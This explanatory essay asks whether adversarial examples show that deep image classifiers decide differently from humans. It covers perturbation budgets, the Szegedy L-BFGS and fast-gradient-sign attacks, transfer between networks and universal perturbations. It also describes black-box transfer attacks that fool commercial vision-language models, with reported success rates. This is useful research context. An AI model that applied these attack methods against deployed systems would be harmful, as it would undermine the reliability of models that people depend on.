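# Adversarial examples as evidence that deep classifiers make decisions differently from humans

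## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, though people would still give it the original label. The alteration is usually too slight to notice. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known case from a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After they shifted every pixel value by a tiny amount, the network labelled the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) repeats both figures). The two pictures look identical to a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, add that a standard PNG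 file cannot store a change this small, and that people who see the change magnified find no meaningful structure in it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first described adversarial examples in deep networks. Many researchers have since taken them as evidence that these networks make decisions differently from humans. One proposed reason is that training teaches the networks only to tell classes apart, not what the members of each class look like. Testing either idea requires defining some terms and deciding what "differently" means.

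### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers: the amounts of red, green and blue at each point. The network passes this list, x, through many layers of arithmetic. The outcome depends on millions of adjustable numbers, the weights (θ), and consists of one raw score z for each class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

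p(class i | x) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The network answers with the class that has the largest value, such as the 57.7% for "panda". Researchers read this value as the probability of the label given the image, but nothing guarantees that it is a sensible probability, as the 99.3% for "gibbon" shows.

Training uses a measure of the network's error called the loss. For an image x with correct label y, the usual loss is −ln p(y|x), which is zero when the network gives the correct label all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss for the original panda image is −ln 0.577, or 0.55. For the altered copy, the network assigns 99.3% to "gibbon", so "panda" can have at most 0.7% and the loss is at least 4.96.

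The gradient is a list of slopes. For each number that enters the calculation, it gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that number alone moves a little. Training takes the gradient with respect to the weights and nudges the weights downhill, over and over, on many labelled photographs. An attack applies the same calculus to the image. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side:

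training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y)

attack: choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y), with δ inside an allowed set

The weights stay fixed during the attack, and δ is the list of changes to the pixel values. For the panda image, Goodfellow and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss once, then changed each pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raised the loss. This gives δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss).

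### How to measure the size of a change

Most papers define the allowed set by limiting one of two norms of δ. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is straight-line distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm δ may have.

RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers by their resistance to attack, uses a default budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a value from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets an attacker raise or lower each stored value by up to 8, so a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the attacker changes all 150,528 values by the full 8, the L2 size of the change is 8/255 × √150,528, or about 12.2. An attacker limited only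 by an L2 budget of 12.2 could instead turn about 49 pixels from pure black to pure white and leave the rest of the photograph unchanged.

The choice of distance measure matters because the altered image has to keep its true label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One 4 and one 9 are only 2.83 apart in the L2 norm, while a 4 covered in random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel is 4.8 from its clean original. The L2 norm therefore places the noisy 4 further from the clean 4 than a 9 can be. In the L-infinity norm, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from its original, which is less than the 0.76 between the closest pair of different digits (leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s).

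The budget ε sets the distance within which researchers assume an attacked image keeps the clean image's label. They copy that label because asking people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive. Ideally, ε would be as large as possible while the copied label stays valid. Goodfellow says it is a common misconception that the budget is a limit on visibility. Elsayed and colleagues used 32 steps out of 255 in their main experiment, enough for viewers to notice on a screen. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the default of 8/255 because simple detection algorithms catch nearly all the images that a standard attack produces at that size. This is a fair objection to the budget as a model of real attackers, but it has little bearing on whether people would still give the image its original label.

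### Robust accuracy and transfer

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attack tried within a given budget. Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 test photographs correctly, and an attack finds a successful alteration for 400 of those. The robust accuracy is then 50%. A better attack might also succeed on some or all of the remaining 500, lowering the figure to 40%, say, or to zero. The measured figure is therefore an upper estimate of accuracy under the best possible attack, and published figures have often been too high. *RobustBench* (2020) gives this as its reason for testing every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, only some of which use the network's internals. It also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the particular defence.

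Transfer is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to also cause errors in another. To measure it, a researcher builds adversarial examples against one network, runs them through a second, and counts the second network's errors. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes how an attacker with no access to a model's gradient can train a substitute model, build adversarial examples against it, and use them on the original model.

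Transfer matters for the comparison with people because an image that fools many networks suggests that they have something in common, whereas an image that fools only the network it was built for could be an accident of one training run. Goodfellow's simplest example is two linear classifiers trained on different subsets of MNIST to tell 3s from 7s. They learn similar weights and so have similar adversarial examples. Experiments are needed to find out whether images that transfer between networks also fool people.

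### Discriminative and generative classifiers

GoogLeNet and most networks like it are discriminative classifiers, which learn only p(y|x), the probability of the label given the image. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely an image is within each class, and gets the label by Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y)p(y)/p(x). Here p(y) is the share of the class among all images, and p(x), the input density, is how probable the image is whatever its label. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) writes p(x) as the sum of p(x|y)p(y) over all the classes, so the model must evaluate every class. If the classes are equally common, it picks the one under which the image is most likely. Suppose the only classes are panda and gibbon, equally common, and an image has a likelihood of 3 × 10⁻⁹ as a panda and 1 × 10⁻⁹ as a gibbon. Bayes' rule gives "panda"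 a probability of 75%. A smear of noise with likelihoods of 3 × 10⁻⁹⁰ and 1 × 10⁻⁹⁰ also gets 75%, because only the ratio counts. The two images have the same p(y|x) but very different p(x), which a generative classifier can use to reject strange inputs and which a discriminative classifier never estimates.

### Three readings of the claim

"Decides differently from humans" can mean that a network gives different answers to the same images, relies on different features, or computes its answers differently. Two systems can differ in one of these ways but not another. Two shoppers who judge tomatoes by colour alone use the same feature, but they will disagree about a half-red one if one shopper is stricter. A classifier that uses grass or sand to tell cows from camels will give the same answers as people on most photographs, but people would call that feature irrelevant. A pocket calculator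 and a child counting on her fingers get the same sum by different procedures.

By definition, a classifier and a human label an adversarial example differently. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this explicit for the two-class case. It writes h for the trained classifier and g for a "ground-truth classifier", which it interprets as how a human would label the input. An image x′ is an adversarial example to x if the two lie within a set distance of each other, if g puts both in the same class, and if h(x) = g(x) but h(x′) ≠ g(x′). The last condition means that the network and the human disagree about x′. The definition excludes pictures of nothing in particular, such as a patch of noise that a network calls a panda, because g gives those a separate label of 0. The definition doesn't guarantee that adversarial examples exist. Researchers discovered that they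 do, and that they lie very close to ordinary photographs.

Some researchers resist defining adversarial examples by human judgment. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that the literature has no consistent definition and adopts OpenAI's, which counts any input that an attacker designed to make a model err. Elsayed and colleagues also reject a definition that requires a departure from human judgment, because it would make adversarial examples for humans impossible. They point out that some questions have answers that don't depend on what people guess, such as whether a number is prime. Photographs have no such independent standard, however, and Elsayed and colleagues count an altered image as misclassified when the network's label differs from the one people gave the clean original. In image recognition, the human label therefore serves as the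 truth under either definition.

In most attack experiments, nobody asks people to label the altered copy, so we don't know whether they would give it that same label. This hardly needs checking for the panda, but it does at larger perturbation budgets or when people see the image only briefly. Experiments in which people judge adversarial images are partly a way to check this.

People and networks also disagree when there is no attacker. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* compared people with standard image networks on 4,800 images, many of them with added noise, and found that the two made different kinds of errors even when they scored about equally well. Some pictures were fairly easy for the networks, yet at least five of the six people who saw them got them wrong. So each can fail where the other succeeds, and an attack is a way to find disagreements deliberately.

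Much of the literature moves quickly from the answers classifiers give to claims about how they reach them. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from the early attacks that classifiers are not learning the concepts that determine the correct label, which is a claim about features. They compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they appear sound only on naturally occurring data. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* treats the look-alike images as evidence of the limits of the analogy between human perception and machine processing, which is a claim about computation. Mądry and colleagues are more cautious. Standard training minimises the average loss on ordinary images and contains no term for an adversary, so in their view the failures reflect a gap between what people trained the network to do and what they assumed it would also learn. If they are right, an adversarial example on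 its own may be better evidence about the training objective than about how the network processes images.

To show that a network relies on different features from humans, researchers have to manipulate those features. Training experiments do this by controlling which patterns in the data predict the label. Distribution shifts, in which a pattern that held in training stops holding, can do it without any attack. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, give the example of CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which very few men are blond. A discriminative network trained to detect blond hair reached 92.4% accuracy overall but only 50.5% on its worst group, because such networks tend to learn the person's gender as a shortcut. Researchers test generative classifiers to find out whether a different training objective removes this reliance. They can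 also have people guess the label that a machine chose. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, report that people guess well, which would suggest some shared features, but *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports agreement near chance once the experimenters control the choice of images and answer options.

Anatomy already shows that the claim about computation is true in one sense. Elsayed and colleagues note that the eye has high resolution only in the central five degrees or so of the visual field, that it moves around a scene, and that the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than feedforward ones. Image networks typically receive a static picture with the same resolution throughout, and the ones in their study have no feedback connections. These differences could be discovered without adversarial examples. It is harder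 to establish whether any of them produces adversarial examples. Relevant evidence comes from mathematical analysis of which properties of a function let a small change flip its output, and from comparisons of robust classifiers with human and monkey vision, which test whether networks that resist attack also come to process images more as brains do. Researchers can easily credit the wrong mechanism. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) examined visual reasoning tasks for which earlier work had suggested that feedback was necessary, and found that it might not be.

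## Attack experiments: what Szegedy and colleagues found

To find out what a network had learned, researchers used to take one unit in a late layer, find the test images that activated it most, and look for a common theme, such as a round stroke at the bottom of a digit. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of units produce themes just as clear, so the individual units may have no special meaning. They also pointed out that this method covers only natural images. It doesn't show how the network responds to other images, including those that differ very slightly from a natural photograph.

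Researchers usually assumed that a correctly classified image x has some small radius ε around it within which a classifier still gives every altered image x + r a high probability of the correct label. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues searched for violations of this assumption.

### The search for the smallest change

The problem that Szegedy and colleagues set themselves was:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

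Here f gives the network's label, l is a wrong label chosen in advance, and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image. This attack minimizes the change needed to produce the label l, whereas the attack that turned the panda into a gibbon fixed the size of the change and raised the loss.

The problem is hard to solve directly because f jumps from one label to another and has no slope to follow. They therefore solved a smoother version:

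minimise c·|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The loss is now measured against the wrong label, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in that label. The number c sets the price of changing pixels. If c is very high, the cheapest solution is to leave the image almost alone, and it keeps its correct label. If c is very low, the image gets the wrong label but changes more than it needs to. A line search tries different values of c to find the point where the label only just flips. (The paper describes this as finding the minimum c. As the formula is printed, though, the smallest change comes from the largest c that still works.)

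For each value of c they ran L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses the gradients from recent steps to estimate how the function curves. They used the box-constrained version, which keeps the pixels in range. The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, with a single valley, but a network's loss has many valleys, so a smaller change than the one the search finds may exist.

### Ostriches and digits

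The best-known results come from AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier that was among the best of its time. Szegedy and colleagues chose "ostrich" as the wrong label, and AlexNet classified every altered photograph in the published figure as an ostrich. They picked the photographs at random and had to magnify the differences between the original and altered versions tenfold to display them.

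Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as √(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²/n), the root-mean-square change per pixel value. It averaged 0.0065 over 64 examples, or about 1.7 steps on the 0 to 255 scale, though some pixels could have changed by more.

Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a network with about a billion weights that had learned from roughly ten million YouTube images without labels. They trained a simple classifier on the network's features to separate cars from everything else, and small changes to the images made it miss cars. Learning features without labels therefore did not prevent the attack, although the classifier itself was still trained to tell two classes apart. The search succeeded on every image they tried in every network.

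Szegedy and colleagues compared six models on MNIST and recorded the average distortion needed to reduce each model's accuracy to zero. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units misclassified 1.64% of clean test digits and required a distortion of 0.058. A linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 7.4% and required 0.062, so it was about as fragile as the deeper network. Another linear classifier, trained with an extreme penalty on large weights, required 0.14 but misclassified 20%.

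As a control, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the digit images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial change, caused no errors in the network with 100-unit layers. Noise of 0.3, five times the size of the adversarial change, caused a 5% error rate. At a standard deviation of 1, people could hardly read the digits, but 51% of classifications were still correct.

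These controls show that the direction of a change matters more than its size. An image of a digit with 784 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. A distortion of 0.058 per pixel moves that point a distance of 0.058 × √784, or 1.6, all in the direction that causes the misclassification. Noise of 0.1 per pixel moves it further, about 2.8, but spreads the movement over all the dimensions, so the point typically moves only 0.1 along any one direction picked beforehand. Random testing would therefore almost never find an adversarial example.

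### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether a harmful direction is an accident of training that depends on the network's random starting weights or the particular digits it saw. They fed the digits altered for each of the six MNIST models to the other five. Digits altered for a network with two 200-unit layers caused a 20.3% error rate in the network with 100-unit layers, and digits altered for the 100-unit network caused a 6.6% error rate in the 200-unit network. Neither network had made any errors on the clean versions of these digits.

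Other high error rates in the same comparison are not evidence of transfer. For example, the heavily penalised linear classifier misread 21.1% of the digits altered for the 100-unit network, about the same as the 21.2% it misread when those digits were clean.

All six models had trained on the same digits, which could explain why they shared errors. For a stricter test, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. The team then altered test digits, which none of the three had trained on.

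| Test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest change that fools A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Smallest change that fools B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Smallest change that fools C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change for A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Change for B, enlarged to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
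| Change for C, enlarged to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes that fool A hardly affect C, which mislabels 5.9% of the changed images, compared with 2.4% for noise of about the same size. This is partly because the search stops just past the point where A changes its label. C's boundary between labels is in a slightly different place, so a change that only just crosses A's boundary often falls short of C's.

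To allow for this, Szegedy and colleagues kept the direction of each change but enlarged it, raising its standard deviation from 0.06 to 0.1. C's error rate rose to 43%. (The printed formula divides by the L2 norm, which would give a far smaller change, but the text and results make the intended size clear.)

Moving a digit along the direction that harms A does 16 times as much damage to C as random noise of the same size, for which the figure is 2.7%. If the direction were an accident of A's training, it would be arbitrary for C and should do only about as much damage as the noise. A and C started from different weights and were trained on different digits, so their common weakness must come from what they shared: the task, the source of the digits, the network design and the training method.

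How well an attack transfers between networks also depends on the digits they were trained on. Enlarged changes designed to fool network A caused a 98% error rate in network B, which had a different design but was trained on the same half of the digits. They caused only a 43% error rate in network C, which had A's design but was trained on the other half. So the changes exploit weaknesses that are partly specific to the training set and partly common to networks that learn the task.

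Some of C's errors on the enlarged digits may have been on digits that people would also find ambiguous, and the paper gives no human labels to check this. A standard deviation of 0.1 over 784 pixels is a straight-line distance of 2.8, which is about the distance between the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example. A change of this length can therefore in principle turn one digit into another. The noise control doesn't rule this out, since the direction of a change matters to people too.

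The team took the transfer results as a sign that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to one model or training set, and that adding them to the training data might help. In a first trial, they trained a small MNIST network on the original data mixed with a changing pool of adversarial examples. Its error on clean test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for ordinary training with a penalty on large weights. They saw this gain only when they made adversarial versions of the hidden layers' outputs as well as of the images.

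### Rare pockets, or regions that are almost everywhere

Szegedy and colleagues were puzzled that a network could generalise well enough to label thousands of unseen images correctly, yet fail on images indistinguishable from them. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of the input space. These pockets would be so rare that a test set almost never includes one, but so densely spread that there is one next to virtually every test image. They compared this to the rational numbers. Every stretch of the number line contains rational numbers, but a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being rational.

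Szegedy and colleagues admitted that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur, and their comparison with the rational numbers cannot be exact. A network's scores change continuously with the pixels, so if "ostrich" scores highest by some margin for one image, it also scores highest for every image close enough to that one. Each error therefore takes up some volume, while the rational numbers take up no length. The enlarged digits also fit poorly with the idea of small pockets. Making a change two-thirds larger should have moved many digits out the far side of a small pocket, but each network still misclassified all the enlarged digits made for it. Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each AlexNet layer could magnify a change, but they said that this does not explain transfer.

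Later measurements suggest that the regions are large. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied an ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network assigned the image to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. They collected many such images for each class and estimated that these spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with only about 10 for natural photographs of a single class. They conclude that the region the network classifies as "cat" fills nearly all of image space, so every image of a dog or an aeroplane is close to it.

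They found similar results in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Even a caption of random letters gave a region of similar dimension. Some of the measured spread must come from the random starting points, but that spread remained after the search only because each starting point had a confident "cat" region nearby.

If this picture is right, misclassified images lie close to every photograph, as the pockets idea held, but they are not rare. They would be missing from test sets because natural photographs occupy so little of the space of possible images.

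### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

People had been attacking simpler classifiers for years before 2013. Spammers misspell telltale words or add words typical of legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, traces the first systematic evasion attacks to linear spam filters. That early work covered linear classifiers and some others with simple boundaries, according to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014). It left out neural networks and most support vector machines (SVMs), which were among the standard classifiers of the time.

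Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended the attack to these models in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), published the same year as the ostrich images. Their main target was software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords in them. The detector computes a score g(x) and flags the file if the score is above zero. The attack follows the gradient of g downhill, and whenever the file has changed by more than a set limit, it steps back to that limit. Removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack only added keywords. Five to ten additions nearly always got a malicious file past a linear SVM. The attack worked almost as well when the researchers had no access to the detector's internals and instead attacked a substitute they had trained on 100 files labelled by the detector.

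Biggio and colleagues also altered a handwritten 3 until a linear SVM classified it as a 7, although the altered image looked only slightly like one. When they added a term that rewarded similarity to real 7s, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits.

Their explanation is an early version of the argument about discriminative training. The score g estimates p(y|x) and does not account for the input density p(x). Where p(x) is close to zero, there are no training examples to keep g's values sensible, and following the gradient can lead into these regions.

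Szegedy and colleagues' experiments added a comparison with people, because a classifier that mislabels a barely changed photograph gives a different answer than people would. Evading a malicious-PDF detector provides little evidence about human judgment, since whether a PDF is malicious depends on what it does to a computer, not how it looks.

The earlier attacks also limit what the ostrich images can show about deep networks in particular. Han and Rubinstein (2017) point out in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* that researchers have fooled logistic regression, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers in the same way. Depth therefore cannot be the whole explanation, as the fragile linear classifiers in the 2013 MNIST experiments had already suggested.

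### How vulnerable ordinary models remain

More than a decade later, ordinary training still doesn't protect image classifiers against adversarial examples. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in Salvatore and colleagues' study labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Adversarially trained networks have higher robust accuracy.

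Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text, are harder to attack because the companies that run the leading ones keep the weights private. Attackers therefore rely on transfer, which means altering an image to fool public models and hoping it also fools the private one. They choose a source photograph and an unrelated target photograph, then alter the source until several public image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers) produce nearly the same numbers for both. They then ask the commercial model to describe the altered source. The attack succeeds if another language model judges the description similar enough to the target.

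Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked the most recent models tested this way in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of photographs, their attack succeeded 60% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Adding two more public models to the set they optimised against raised the two OpenAI figures to 73% and 75%.

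Attacks on the GPT-6 models succeeded much less often when the changes were smaller. Success fell to between 44% and 51% at a budget of 8/255, and no attack they tried did better than 20% at 4/255. The attack that produced the ostrich images needed far smaller changes, but it could use AlexNet's own gradient.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about an image before it answers, and succeeded 98% of the time. In some cases its output mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still described the target scene. The extra reasoning did not help much, probably because it relied on visual features that the attack had already changed.

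Attack success rates vary widely between models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested small open models and found that attacks on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B succeeded more than 45% of the time at the larger budgets, while attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every budget.

Success rates vary just as much from one attack to the next. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports a success rate of up to 20% on GPT-4o with a perturbation budget of 16/255, whereas the attack by Zhao and colleagues reached 99% on the same model with the same budget. Different ways of counting success may account for some of this gap.

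Transfer to commercial models is weaker evidence of a common weakness than transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, because the public encoders and the commercial models may have learned from many of the same web images, or may even share components. Outsiders cannot check this. The attacks still show that leading models can describe a scene that a person would not see in the same picture.

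### What an attack can establish about how a model decides

One successful attack is enough to refute the assumption that every correctly classified image can be changed by up to a given amount without being misclassified. This is strong evidence about the answers a network gives, but much weaker evidence about the features that lead to them.

When a tiny change makes AlexNet label a photograph of a bus an ostrich, the change may contain a faint texture that does go with ostriches in the training photographs but is too weak for people to notice. Or it may push the image in a direction where the ostrich score happens to rise steeply, although nothing about real ostriches corresponds to it. The label and the distortion would be the same in both cases. Transfer is also consistent with both explanations. Networks A and C could share a weakness because both learned the same faint patterns from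 MNIST, or because the scores of networks with that design tend to rise steeply in the same directions. Distinguishing the two explanations requires training experiments.

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is secure. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, neural networks at first seemed much more secure than SVMs because their scores were almost flat away from the boundary, which left the attack with little slope to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled files towards legitimate examples, the attack succeeded. *Wild Patterns* describes a similar case, in which two researchers proposed a nonlinear malware detector that they believed would resist evasion and later broke detectors of that kind themselves.

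Earlier transfer attacks succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at most 20% of the time, which could have been mistaken for robustness. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) covered up parts of each image, asked an open model what it saw, and concentrated the changes on the regions that most affected its answers. Their attack succeeded 64% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the same budget of 16/255 and without querying Claude while building the images. The 2% success rate on Phi-3.5-Vision may likewise be low mainly because the attack was weak.

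The search for the ostrich images used AlexNet's gradient at every step. Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels, and people have only ever faced images built to fool something else. *Wild Patterns* says that a security system's resistance to an attack aimed elsewhere is no evidence of how it would handle a stronger attack aimed at the system itself, and the same reasoning applies to people. When people still see a bus where AlexNet reports an ostrich, they clearly disagree with the network about that picture, but human vision may have adversarial examples of its own that nobody has been able to search for in the same way.

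## Mathematical analysis: why a small change can flip the output

The attacks of 2013 showed that tiny changes can flip a network's label, but not why such small changes are enough. An explanation has to identify a property of the network, or of the images, that turns a small difference in the input into a large difference in the scores. If human vision lacks that property, the explanation also shows one way people and networks differ.

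### How far each layer can stretch a change

Szegedy and colleagues worked out, for each layer of AlexNet, the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. Mathematicians call this factor a Lipschitz constant. It is a number L for which

‖φ(x + r) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for every x and r

Here φ(x) is the layer's output and the lengths are L2 norms. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants, and replaces negative results with zero. The constants cancel when we subtract one output from the other, and replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two numbers further apart. So L is at most the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector.

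For layers in sequence, the factors multiply. The bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for AlexNet's five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected ones, which gives a product of about 790,000. (Pooling layers cannot enlarge a difference. The product leaves out the normalisation layers, which have a bound of their own.)

This bound is large enough to allow adversarial examples but doesn't prove that any exist. The network would reach the full 790,000 only if the direction that the first layer stretches most came out as the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight layers. Suppose one layer multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 10 and the vertical by 0.1, and the next does the reverse. Each layer has a bound of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged.

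A small bound would be more informative. If L were 1 for a whole network and the correct class led by 10 points of raw score, no change r with an L2 norm below about 7.1 could flip the label, because the gap between two scores can change by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖. With L at 790,000, the same calculation rules out a flip only for changes smaller than 0.000009, while one step in one colour value is 0.004. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalising each layer's bound during training.

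### Many tiny changes that add up

Early speculation blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite in 2014: the networks are too linear. Their argument starts with a single score, computed by multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results, w·x. An attacker who adds a change η gets

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

If no entry of η may exceed ε in size, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every one with a negative weight, so η = ε · sign(w). Every term of w·η is then positive, and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values.

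Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 on the panda. With that ε, a photograph of n = 150,528 pixel values, and an average weight of m = 0.01, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "gibbon" against "panda", the odds grow by a factor of about 38,000, even though the change to each pixel value adds an average of only 0.00007 to the score.

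Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the output. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value goes up or down by 0.007 at random, most of the contributions cancel. The typical total is εm√n, about 0.027, which changes the odds by 3%. This explains why Gaussian noise had little effect in the 2013 experiments and why training on noise gives little protection against deliberate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits with random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, and a deliberate attack of that size still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the type of noise used in training, compared with 89.4% without noise training.

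Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. The most common unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the whole network is exactly linear until some unit switches on or off. Over a short distance, the loss should therefore follow its slope, and the most damaging change should be close to

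η = ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that produced the altered panda. The formula is exact for a linear classifier with two classes.

On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25. That is a large change, but the digits' pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits. A linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at an ε of 0.1.

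The success of a single step is evidence for the linear explanation, because if the loss curved sharply, its slope at the clean image would not reliably predict its value some distance away. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the network's ten raw scores for one handwritten 4 as the step size ε varies. The scores move along nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer stays the same over a wide range of ε.

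If linearity is to blame, a classifier that responds in a very different way should fail differently. Goodfellow and colleagues tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares the image with a template μ for each class. In its simplest form, the output is

p(y = 1 | x) = exp(−β‖x − μ‖²)

An RBF unit's output is close to one only when x is near the template, and it falls towards zero as x moves away in any direction. Under the same attack, the RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits, so its output for those errors amounted to "no match".

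RBF networks resist attack but generalise poorly, because a template matches only digits written and placed in nearly the same way. When Goodfellow and colleagues built deeper models with enough RBF behaviour to resist attack, the models could not even fit their training data well. The researchers concluded that models that are easy to optimise are easy to perturb.

### Why different models make the same mistake

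The linear explanation may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. A change η raises the loss whenever it points even partly along the gradient, so changes in many different directions are harmful. Two models with similar gradients will share many of these directions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, which learns similar weights from different sets of training examples.

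"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tests whether different models make the same mistakes on adversarial digits. The digits were built against a deep maxout network, then given to a linear classifier and an RBF network. When the maxout network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the maxout and RBF networks were both wrong, they did so 54.3% of the time.

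Both figures are far above the 11% expected from guessing evenly among the nine wrong digits. The 54.3% may partly reflect similarities between digits, since a damaged 4 looks more like a 9 than a 0. The RBF network may also be partly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded this from a separate comparison, where it gave the same answer as the linear classifier 53.6% of the time. Either way, the extra agreement with the linear classifier fits their proposal, though they say the proposal does not explain all the shared mistakes.

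Averaging several networks gives little protection if they share weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. The group's error rate was 91.1% under an attack designed against all twelve networks, and 87.9% under an attack designed against only one of them.

### One change for thousands of photographs

If direction matters more than the particular image, the same change should work on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) searched for a single change that would flip the labels of most photographs. Their algorithm starts with no change and goes through a set of 10,000 training photographs. When the current change does not flip a photograph's label, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it, and shrinks the total to the size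 limit if necessary. It goes through the set again until the change flips enough labels.

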